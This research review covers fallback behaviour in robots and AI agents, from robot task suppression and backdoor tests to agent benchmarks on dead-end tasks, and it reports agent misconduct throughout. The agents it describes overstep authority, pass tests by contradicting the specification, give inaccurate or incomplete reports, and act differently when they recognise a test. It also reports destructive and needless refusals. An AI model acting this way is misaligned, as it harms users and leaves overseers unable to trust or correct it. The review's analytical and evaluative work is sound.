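
In these experiments the robot was allowed to finish its task as long as it avoided accidents, but Liu and colleagues studied tasks that the robot must not finish at all. In their takeover tests, some policies turned on a stove that they had left off when starting from the beginning. These tests were part of a larger comparison from November 2026, all of it done in simulation.

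The paper's own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), starts from recorded demonstrations of the forbidden task. It keeps the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the written instruction, but replaces the demonstrated movements with commands to hold still. It also keeps the gripper command recorded at each moment, so the gripper stays open or closed as it was. Every stage of the demonstration gets such a target, so the network learns what to do both at the start and when the bottle is already in the air.

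An output of zero can still move the robot's arm. The network outputs each movement on a scale fitted to the training data, where −1 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest values. If a movement ranged from −0.2 to 0.6, holding still would require an output of −0.5, and an output of 0 would move the arm by 0.2. A network whose outputs faded to zero on unfamiliar images would therefore keep the arm moving.

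SAFI trains on two kinds of example at once. The quantity it minimises is

error on the forbidden task, measured against the holding commands + error on permitted tasks, measured against the original movements

with equal weight on both. The training is short, at 300 updates.

### The takeover tests

Liu and colleagues tested 11 forbidden tasks, including putting bowls on plates, putting groceries in a basket and placing a bottle on a rack. The original policy began each task, and a retrained policy took over either early or midway. The early takeover came ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper, and the midway takeover came halfway between that point and completion.

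SAFI was compared with six other ways of suppressing a task. Gradient ascent trains the network to make larger errors on the forbidden task, and gradient difference does the same while also training it on permitted tasks. NPO-RT uses the forbidden movements as examples of what to avoid. RMU scrambles the network's internal signals when it is given the forbidden task. VLA-Forget edits selected parts of the network in stages. Refusal fine-tuning trains the network to return the arm to its home position.

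The table averages results over three groups of tasks. A physical incident mainly means that an object, held or not, falls more than 10 centimetres.

| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
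| Gradient difference | 0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| NPO-RT | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| RMU | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

After a takeover, NPO-RT completes the forbidden task in nearly a third of runs. In a test that always starts from the beginning, it almost never completes that task and keeps all of the robot's other skills.

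The incident counts are harder to interpret. Most of the original policy's incidents came from the basket tasks, and all of those occurred in runs where the item ended up in the basket. Letting go above a basket is part of the task, so some recorded drops were harmless. The 10-centimetre threshold also excludes shorter drops that could still break a glass.

SAFI's lead over refusal fine-tuning comes mostly from the stove task. Refusal fine-tuning did slightly better on the bowl tasks (0% against SAFI's 3.4%), but it turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and 100% of midway ones. Its stove training had usually interrupted the task before the point of the midway takeover, so it had little practice with those states. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that holding works better than going home. The choice of fallback can still matter, because in the bottle task refusal fine-tuning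 prevented every placement but caused an incident in 65% of midway takeovers.

SAFI's record of zero incidents also reflects the choice of tasks, all of which had passed the scripted-hold check. The record therefore measures how well the network learned to hold where holding is safe, but it doesn't measure how often holding is safe.

### Which part of the training mattered

Liu and colleagues removed parts of SAFI to find out why it worked. Without the holding targets, further practice on permitted tasks changed almost nothing, and the robot still completed the forbidden tasks in at least 99.7% of takeovers.

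They then kept the holding targets but used only those from before the gripper first closed. The resulting policies suppressed the tasks from the start, yet completed 100% of the bowl tasks and 98.7% of the basket tasks after a takeover. When they spread the same number of training examples over the whole demonstration, completion fell to 0.6% in both groups of tasks. The difference therefore came from which stages the examples covered.

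Teaching a robot to decline an instruction when its gripper is empty does not teach it what to do when the gripper is full, and its network still contains the original movements.

### A broken robot can look restrained

When Liu and colleagues trained only on the holding targets, without any permitted tasks, the robot's success on permitted tasks fell from over 94% to zero. It completed none of the forbidden bowl tasks, a better result than full SAFI's, and had no incidents with them. A test limited to forbidden tasks would have ranked it as the safest policy, even though it could no longer complete any permitted tasks.

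Gradient ascent also left the robot unable to complete any permitted task, but for a different reason. In every takeover run, the policy sent the arm commands at the limit of what the controller accepts. On the bowl and basket tasks, the object in the gripper ended up an average of 64 centimetres from where it had been at takeover. When the policy ran from the start of the task, it completed the forbidden goal in only 1.1% of runs, because the robot was too clumsy to succeed rather than because it showed restraint.

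Tests on permitted tasks show that both policies are faulty, and the physical record shows how they differ. The policy trained only to hold is over-conservative, while the gradient-ascent policy is incompetent. The difference matters to people nearby because an incompetent arm may hit them while failing at its task.

### A hold has to last

SAFI moved the held object by 3.1 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.3 centimetres for the scripted hold. The gripper was still touching the object at the end of 97.3% of runs.

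SAFI did much worse on one task than on the rest. The robot had picked up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish and had to keep it off the plate, but SAFI still put it there in 27.5% of midway takeovers. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the midway tests from 220 control steps to 440, completions of this task rose to 37.5%, while the share of runs that ended with the gripper touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The other three bowl tasks had no completions at either length. So a hold can look successful only because the test ended early, and a robot that is holding an object needs someone to take over before its grip fails.

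The method also kept the rate of forbidden tasks at 0% when Liu and colleagues reworded the instructions or gave the images a warmer tint. But they ran those tests only from the beginning of three tasks, so they didn't establish whether the method also works when reworded instructions arrive halfway through a task.

In another test, the researchers planted a *backdoor*, a hidden association that made the robot put a particular box where an attacker wanted it. The affected policy did so in 87.5% of takeovers. SAFI and five of the other methods reduced this to zero. One of the five, RMU, had failed in half of the ordinary takeovers, so a method's success at suppressing one kind of behaviour is weak evidence that it will suppress another.

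Liu and colleagues trained each policy with a single random seed and used one family of robot networks. They haven't tested the method on a physical robot, where a motor can overheat or a wet bottle can slip. They also note that a robot holding an unstable object may need to make a controlled movement, such as setting it down, which SAFI doesn't teach.

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

A robot sometimes needs to move instead of stopping. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital robot meeting two or three stretchers in a narrow corridor. The stretchers travel at 3 metres per second and fill the usable width, so the robot can't pass them, and if it stops it stays in their way.

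Retreating only postpones the problem, because a stretcher can move faster than the robot, whose top speed is 2.85 metres per second. If the robot is driving at full speed towards a stretcher 24 metres away, the limit of its sensors, it needs about 3.4 seconds at maximum acceleration to reverse direction, and by then the gap is 14 metres. The stretcher would close that gap in another 93 seconds, so the robot would need about 265 metres of clear corridor behind it. The practical answer is for the robot to enter a side room, let the stretchers pass and come out again.

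The method gives the robot a library of fallbacks, all designed by engineers, including stopping, reversing and moving in 12 other directions. As the robot drives, the program adds a manoeuvre for entering each nearby room whose door it can reach. It simulates every fallback for 7.2 seconds and discards those that would cause a collision. Each remaining fallback defines a range of commands that the robot can safely use now, and the program selects the fallback with the widest range. The robot then uses the command in that range closest to the one its task controller issued.

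Suppose the task controller requests an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. One fallback permits 1.2 to 1.7, and another permits −1.7 to 1.0. A program that minimises interference would select the first range and accelerate at 1.5. The method of Kim and colleagues accelerates at 1.0 because it selects the wider range, which leaves the robot more ways to respond if conditions change.

They ran 100 test cases, each with 50 moving people as well as the stretchers.

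| Method | Fallbacks available | Reached the goal | Collided or had no valid command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single-fallback methods | Retracing the route | 0–14% | 86–100% |
| Two methods that minimise interference | Full library | 0–1% | 96–100% |
| Policy Library CBF | Full library | 86% | 12% |

The single-fallback methods unsurprisingly failed, since Kim and colleagues chose a situation that retracing the route can't resolve. The comparison with the two methods that minimised interference is more informative. One of them differed from Kim and colleagues' method only in how it selected a fallback, and it reached the goal in only 1% of cases. The robot had a suitable fallback but used it too late because, as Kim and colleagues explain, its selection rule can favour staying on the route until there is no longer time to turn off.

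The same research group found that how much a library helps depends on the surroundings. In a simulated road test with a patch of black ice, methods that could only brake failed in 62% to 78% of trials, while the library method never failed. But when a simulated drone flew among 48 moving obstacles, one method with a single fallback succeeded in 99% of trials, so there was almost no room for improvement.

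The physical tests were easier than the simulated corridor. A small wheeled robot drove for three minutes in a 4-by-3-metre area while three people walked through it, and external cameras supplied everyone's position. A real drone avoided obstacles that existed only in software. These tests show that the program runs fast enough on real machines, but no physical robot had to find a room and get out of a stretcher's way. Even in simulation, a fallback that is safe for 7.2 seconds may lead to a dead end after that.

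### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose trying fallbacks in a fixed order instead. In their system, a policy proposes several short sequences of actions, a trained network ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a shield removes any that break a physical limit. If none remains, the robot works through a *fallback ladder*:

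1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse along the recent path to the last state in which some action was permitted.
3. Replan with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
4. Call a person to take remote control, and save the recording for later training.

Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, argue that developers should report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides. Otherwise, a robot that stops constantly would look like the best one. They tested several configurations on simulated arm tasks, running each configuration 600 times.

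| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield, no ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield, random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Adding the shield to the policy prevented most collisions, but hardly any of the runs that avoided a collision this way succeeded. More of them ended with the robot stuck. The robot that chose at random among permitted actions would have seemed better than the one that ranked its actions without a shield if they were judged by collisions alone. It had fewer collisions but completed about half as many tasks.

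The figures suggest that reporting the collision rate and the fallback rate isn't enough. The random robot fell back on 12% of occasions and the shielded policy on 11%, but their success rates were 31% and 55%. Only the success and stuck rates show how much worse the random robot was. A fallback rate also doesn't distinguish necessary fallbacks from needless ones, which would require checking whether a permitted route existed each time.

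Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often the robot reaches each fallback level, but their own results combine all four levels into one number. Braking for half a second and calling a remote operator have very different consequences, and a hospital choosing between two robots would want to know which one calls for help more often.

The ladder also doesn't specify when the robot should move to the next rung. The robot tries each in turn until one succeeds, and the verified stop is supposed to be available at all times, so if coming to rest counts as success, the robot will never reverse or call anyone. If success means being able to continue the task, the robot has to stay safe at each rung while it tries the next. In the hospital corridor, a stretcher 24 metres away would reach a stopped robot in 8 seconds, which is probably too little time to try reversing, make a new plan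 and get an answer from a person.

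## Language-model agents given tasks with no permitted route

The limits on a hospital robot are distances and speeds, which a program can check many times a second. A language-model agent usually gets its limits in ordinary sentences alongside the task, and often nothing enforces them. Whether an unenforced limit holds depends on what the agent does when reaching the goal would require breaking it.

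### What success and failure prove

In each of ScopeBench's dead-end tasks, Caldwell and colleagues place behind the boundary a code that the agent can't guess. An agent that submits the code must have crossed the boundary, but an agent can also cross it without submitting the code. The share of restricted runs that end with the right code is therefore only a lower limit on the share that include a violation.

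Success proves this only if the code hasn't leaked and the task has no permitted route that everyone missed. The maintainers check for both problems before they accept a task, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out every leak or alternative route.

### Eight models on thirty tasks

All 30 ScopeBench tasks are simulated security tests of web applications. A client asks the agent to check a reported weakness and puts certain systems, accounts or operations off limits. Each of eight models attempted every task three times without these limits, three times with them stated in a short casual message, and three times with them stated in a formal document. This gave 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them restricted.

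| Model | Submitted the code without the limit | Submitted the code despite the limit | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |
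| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% |

Adherence is the share of restricted runs in which the agent did not submit the code and a second AI system that read the record found no other breach of the limit.

Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and twice as adherent. The evidence for the difference in adherence is stronger, because the 95% confidence intervals for adherence don't overlap (57% to 82% for Opus and 22% to 48% for Sonnet), while those for capability do.

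The limit cut Opus's rate of submitting the code from 81.1% to 9.4%, but Opus still broke the limit in an estimated 30% of restricted runs. The first two columns alone would therefore make it look more restrained than it was.

### Violations that leave no result

Across all eight models, 227 restricted runs ended with the right code. The second AI system, which Caldwell and colleagues call the judge, found violations in another 331.

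In 46 of those 331 runs, the agent obtained the code and then withheld it. Haiku 4.5 did this 13 times, Qwen3.6 11 times and Sonnet 4.6 nine times. Caldwell and colleagues often saw an agent cross the boundary, recognise that it had done so, and search for a permitted alternative until it ran out of turns. These agents fell back too late to respect the limit. If the limit protects a client's confidential data, leaving the data out of a report doesn't undo the access, and a client who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent accessed the data. In the other 285 runs, the agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the code.

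The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which had to cite the action that broke the limit. Caldwell and colleagues first compared its verdicts with the majority view of five people on 100 runs. It flagged every run that the majority considered a violation, but also nine of the 26 that the majority considered compliant. The people had also disagreed about eight of those nine, with at least one of the five flagging each of the eight.

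Those 100 runs had been available during the judge's development, so an expert then labelled another 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. All of the new runs had ended without the code, and the judge had flagged 50 of them as violations. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the other 50 runs. At that rate, about 93 of the judge's 331 violations would be false alarms. Correcting for this raises adherence to 77.4% for Opus 4.8 and 38.1% for Sonnet 4.6, and leaves the order of the eight models unchanged.

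The audit is less reassuring about missed violations. It found none in 50 unflagged runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean around 50 missed violations among the 882 runs the judge cleared. The correction also assumes the judge makes errors equally often for every model, which a sample of 100 runs can't establish.

### Why weak models look safe

Trinity Large Thinking had the highest adherence but was also one of the two least capable models, so it may rarely have reached the boundary. An agent that reached the boundary in one run out of five and crossed it every time would have 80% adherence, ten points higher than Opus 4.8.

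Reporting capability alongside adherence exposes this problem but doesn't fully correct for it, because an agent can break the limit even when it is too weak to reach the goal. Trinity and Nemotron were equally capable by this measure, yet the judge found violations in 36 of Nemotron's runs that ended without a submitted code and in 16 of Trinity's.

### Telling the agent how to stop

Using a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference to the violation rate. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the casual message. Opus 4.8 broke the limit 11 points more often with the casual message and Qwen3.6 8 points less often, but with only 30 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

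In the helpdesk task described earlier, the casual message forbids certain changes but doesn't cover what to do if the code is unreachable. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested instructions that do cover this case. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the specification required 2. They told the agent to follow the specification, so any program that passed the altered tests violated that instruction.

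The study covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. These models are now old, so their violation rates are mostly of historical interest, but the effect of the instructions is still informative. On short programming problems, GPT-5 passed tests that contradicted the specification in 92% of runs when it was instructed only to implement the function and pass the tests. The rate fell to 1% when it was instructed to stop and explain any such conflict. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems, so they don't seem to have caused much needless stopping.

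Instructions helped less on tasks with a large body of existing code, where the stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues then gave the agent a specific phrase to submit if it found an error in the task, which ended the run and flagged it for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on solvable tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

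These were changes to the instructions, not to training, so their effect is separate from that of rewarding an agent for falling back. They suggest that designers should tell an agent how to stop as well as what it must not do. ScopeBench didn't test this, because both of its versions stated the same prohibition.

When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after learning which tests had failed, the average violation rate rose from 33% to 38%. Agents may be more likely to try forbidden methods after permitted ones fail.

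### Pressure from a target

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) kept the constraint the same and varied the pressure to reach the goal. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 simulated workplace scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has a target of 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The agent should invite those 30 and miss the target.

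Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to make sure it meets the target, while the other only mentions what meeting the target would achieve. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. The table shows the share of runs with an intentional violation in the current version of the benchmark, and the average score.

| Model | Target mentioned | Target ordered | Average score, both versions |
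|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 1.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 1.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 1.34 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 1.67 |
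| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 1.82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 2.56 |

Agents violated the constraint only somewhat more often when the instructions ordered them to meet the target (about 34% of scenarios) than when the instructions only mentioned it (29%). In 30 of 473 pairs of runs, the agent violated the constraint only in the milder version. Li and colleagues call this "proactive deception", but each model ran each version once, and a small change in wording might change whether an agent violates the constraint.

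Llama 4 Maverick is another weak model that looks safer than it is. It had the second-lowest rate of intentional violations, but its average score was more than twice GPT-5.5's. Most of the difference must come from scores of 1 and 2, which cover negligence and errors the agent corrected itself.

Violation rates also varied between similar scenarios. In two of them, the agent had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. Agents preparing a journal submission broke the constraint in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for those preparing a grant renewal. A designer who had tested only the grant renewal scenario would have had little warning about the journal submission one.

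Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of these violations. When Li and colleagues later had each model judge the records of its own runs, the models classified 247 of the 298 violations as unethical. But judging a finished record with a scoring guide is easier than noticing the problem while working towards a target, so a model can have the relevant knowledge without applying it during the task.

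Newer models didn't reliably commit fewer violations. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, though with only 40 scenarios its true violation rate could be as high as 9%.

### Overstepping when a permitted route exists

Most real tasks have a permitted route to the goal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) included such a route in every task of AuthorizationBench, the benchmark they present in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built its 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In a typical example, an agent is asked which emails could be deleted but has no authority to delete them.

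In a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. These figures may be too low, because the judges looked only for actions that the test's designers had specified in advance.

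Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). The rate was also not significantly lower when overstepping would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it wouldn't (20.8%). An evaluation that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed over a third of the overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to notice. The simulated user also always replied and never approved anything outside the agent's authority, whereas a busy person might approve such an action by mistake.

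*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates among capable models. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models each completed more than 90% of the tasks, but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues generally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overstepped. The boundaries also often came from professional norms instead of a stated rule.

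A permitted route makes it easier to score weak models fairly, because researchers can count the runs that finish the task within the limits. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9% of runs but finished within the limits in only 25%. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% and finished within the limits in 40%. Ministral 3 14B did best by this measure, at 63%, though it was neither the most capable model nor the least likely to overstep.

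How a system presents the agent's options can matter too. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied pairs of agents that each had their own work but could interfere with the other's. In an experiment with three models, agents always had the tool they needed to interfere, but none did so unless the system listed interference among the available actions. Once it was listed, competition and a stated payoff made interference much more common. In a comparison across models, earlier models interfered about nine times in ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 episodes on the same test.

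### Correct answers that fail a safety check

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for safety failures on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging appointments and checking bills. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder 1.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They met every requirement for a correct answer in 26,151 of 53,100 runs, but failed a safety requirement in 2,589 of those (9.9%). They failed a safety requirement in about 21% of the remaining runs.

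The figure of 2,589 is less certain than the counts of submitted codes in ScopeBench. An AI judge graded most of the tasks, and when people checked 17 of its recorded safety failures, they agreed with only ten. Some of the requirements also measure whether the answer is complete. In the tasks intended for public release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to make sure someone would pick up a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it.

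An agent that does nothing has perfect adherence in ScopeBench, but in ShellBench it fails any safety requirement that calls for action, so weak models don't look safe there. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of fully correct runs and the lowest rate of safety failures (9.4%), while DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest models, had the highest rate of safety failures (24.4%). This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that capable models overstep more, because forgetting a necessary precaution and taking a forbidden shortcut are different errors.

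### Reporting the obstacle

An agent that stops before taking a forbidden action still has to explain why it stopped. The ScopeBench judge checks for forbidden actions, so an agent that reports the obstacle gets the same score as one that quits silently. But the report matters to the user. Suppose an agent has to add up sales from four regional files and one is missing. If it adds up the other three without mentioning the gap, the user has no reason to doubt a total that is too low, whereas a user who knows about the gap can look for the fourth file.

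Newer models can be worse at reporting obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Like the results from ImpossibleBench, this suggests that whether a model reports an obstacle depends partly on whether it has been asked to.

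Training an agent not to give up may make the problem harder. OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on communicating its actions. Persistence is useful if a permitted route exists, but an agent may not be able to tell when there is no such route and persisting is dangerous.

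### Refusals that do damage

Refusing can itself cause harm. In the November 2026 post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad argues that an agent should refuse by stopping and notifying the user, without taking any action against them. The post's examples of a *destructive refusal* include an agent that locks a user out of their own system and one that leaves notes to prevent other copies of itself from completing the task. The company that provides the agent may still ban an account or notify the authorities, but hadad thinks the agent shouldn't make that decision.

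The most persuasive argument in the post is about security. If an agent locks out anyone who appears to be doing something terrible, an attacker can use a planted file or a forged email to frame an innocent user and get them locked out. hadad also imagines an agent that mistakes routine maintenance of a hospital's records system for an attack and locks the system while doctors need it. Developers train agents to resist persuasion after a refusal, so the staff might struggle to persuade the agent to unlock it.

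hadad also argues that training an agent to sabotage users when it judges this to be justified may teach it to do so in other situations. That is a reasonable worry, given how unpredictably trained behaviour can carry over, but the post gives no experimental evidence for it. Serious criminals, meanwhile, could isolate their agents from anything worth locking, so most of the harm would fall on legitimate users.

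The recommendation to stop works best before the agent has changed anything. An agent that has moved money out of one account but not yet into another does damage by stopping, just as a robot may by letting go of a bottle. The agent may need to finish or reverse the transfer before it refuses to continue. This is consistent with the main point of the post, since restoring an earlier state is different from acting against the user.

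### Measuring needless refusal

An agent that refused every restricted task in ScopeBench would have 100% adherence. To detect this over-conservatism, a benchmark also needs tasks in which the agent should go ahead. The original programming problems serve this purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. If an agent stopped on 90% of the contradictory tasks and 85% of the solvable ones, it would hardly be responding to the contradiction.

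*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios, each describing an instruction and a proposed action. The model had to choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios as a standard for comparison. The models failed to act in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted, and went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most would not have.

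| Model | Held back when most students would act | Acted when most students would not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 29.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.8% | 58.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol each did best of the ten models on one error and badly on the other, which suggests a trade-off. But GPT-OSS-20B did poorly on both, so some models are worse at judging these cases. The labels are also uncertain, because the students were unanimous on only about half of the scenarios. Some refusals that seem needless may match the dissenting student's view.

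Overall agreement with people can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checked for risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule failed a more specific test using 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect. One pair, for example, contrasts moving a file to the bin with deleting it permanently. The rule's decision changed in only nine pairs, whereas the models responded in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

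These were judgments about actions someone else had proposed. When the models had to carry out the tasks themselves, they all stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test that only asks a model what it would do may therefore exaggerate both its caution and its needless refusals.

When given explicit rules, three of the models made almost no errors, including in some tasks where they used tools. Agents in ScopeBench also had explicit rules but broke them far more often. Differences between the models may explain part of this, but another likely reason is that the ScopeBench agents could reach their goal only by breaking a rule.

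### Are dead ends too artificial?

The usual objection to dead-end tasks is that agents in real use normally have a permitted way to reach their goal. Caldwell and colleagues accept this and suggest that the violation rates they measured are an upper limit on how often the same agents would break the rules if a permitted route existed. That seems plausible, because an agent that can succeed within the rules has less reason to break them.

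The other benchmarks don't show whether having a permitted route changes how often agents break a limit. Sonnet 4.6 broke the limit in about 66% of restricted runs in ScopeBench and in 57% of runs in the tasks of Cao and colleagues, where permitted routes existed. But the tasks and limits differed too much to compare the two figures directly. A proper test would measure violations on the same tasks, under the same limit, with and without a permitted route, which none of these benchmarks does.

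Dead ends are worth testing even if they are rare. Permissions expire, files go missing and targets turn out to be unattainable, but an agent may handle thousands of tasks before it meets such a case. Testing only ordinary tasks would produce too few dead ends to measure how it responds. The violation rate measured on dead ends applies only to those cases. If an agent breaks the limit in 30% of dead ends and one task in 1,000 is a dead end, dead ends would add about three violations per 10,000 tasks to any it commits when a permitted route exists.

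### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. ScopeBench tasks resemble the puzzles in security competitions, where players search for hidden codes. Caldwell and colleagues point out that this could bias the results in either direction. A model might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it treats the boundary as part of a game.

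OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra independently, concluded for this reason that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

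Other results also suggest caution about the 0%. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different kind of simulation. The improvement in OpenAI's test may be real but not extend to every situation in which the model could overstep. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra notes more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

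A high violation rate is informative even if the model knows it is being tested. If it breaks a clear limit in half of its runs while someone is obviously checking, there is little reason to expect better behaviour when nobody is checking, unless it took the test for a game. A rate near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have complied only because it recognised the test. Researchers can make tests less recognisable, and Caldwell and colleagues suggest replacing the hidden codes with results that look like ordinary work. Researchers could also run the same dead end in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. A large difference in adherence would be a warning, but there might be no difference if the model recognised both as tests.

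## What deployed vehicles and software agents have done

Records of real use don't depend on whether a model recognises a test, but they seldom include how often a fallback worked. If a city receives 20 complaints about robotaxis that stopped in a dangerous place, there could have been 20 failures in 25 stops or in 25,000.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority warned that reports of robotaxis blocking traffic probably covered only a fraction of cases. Most reports came in late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call the emergency number. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes this warning and adds that the department, which licenses driverless cars, had learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

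In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it. The company must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The definition excludes a car that pulls over safely out of traffic. It also seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane while it waits for advice from remote staff and then drives on by itself. Companies must also report their total mileage, which lets the DMV calculate immobilizations per mile but not the share of fallbacks that work.

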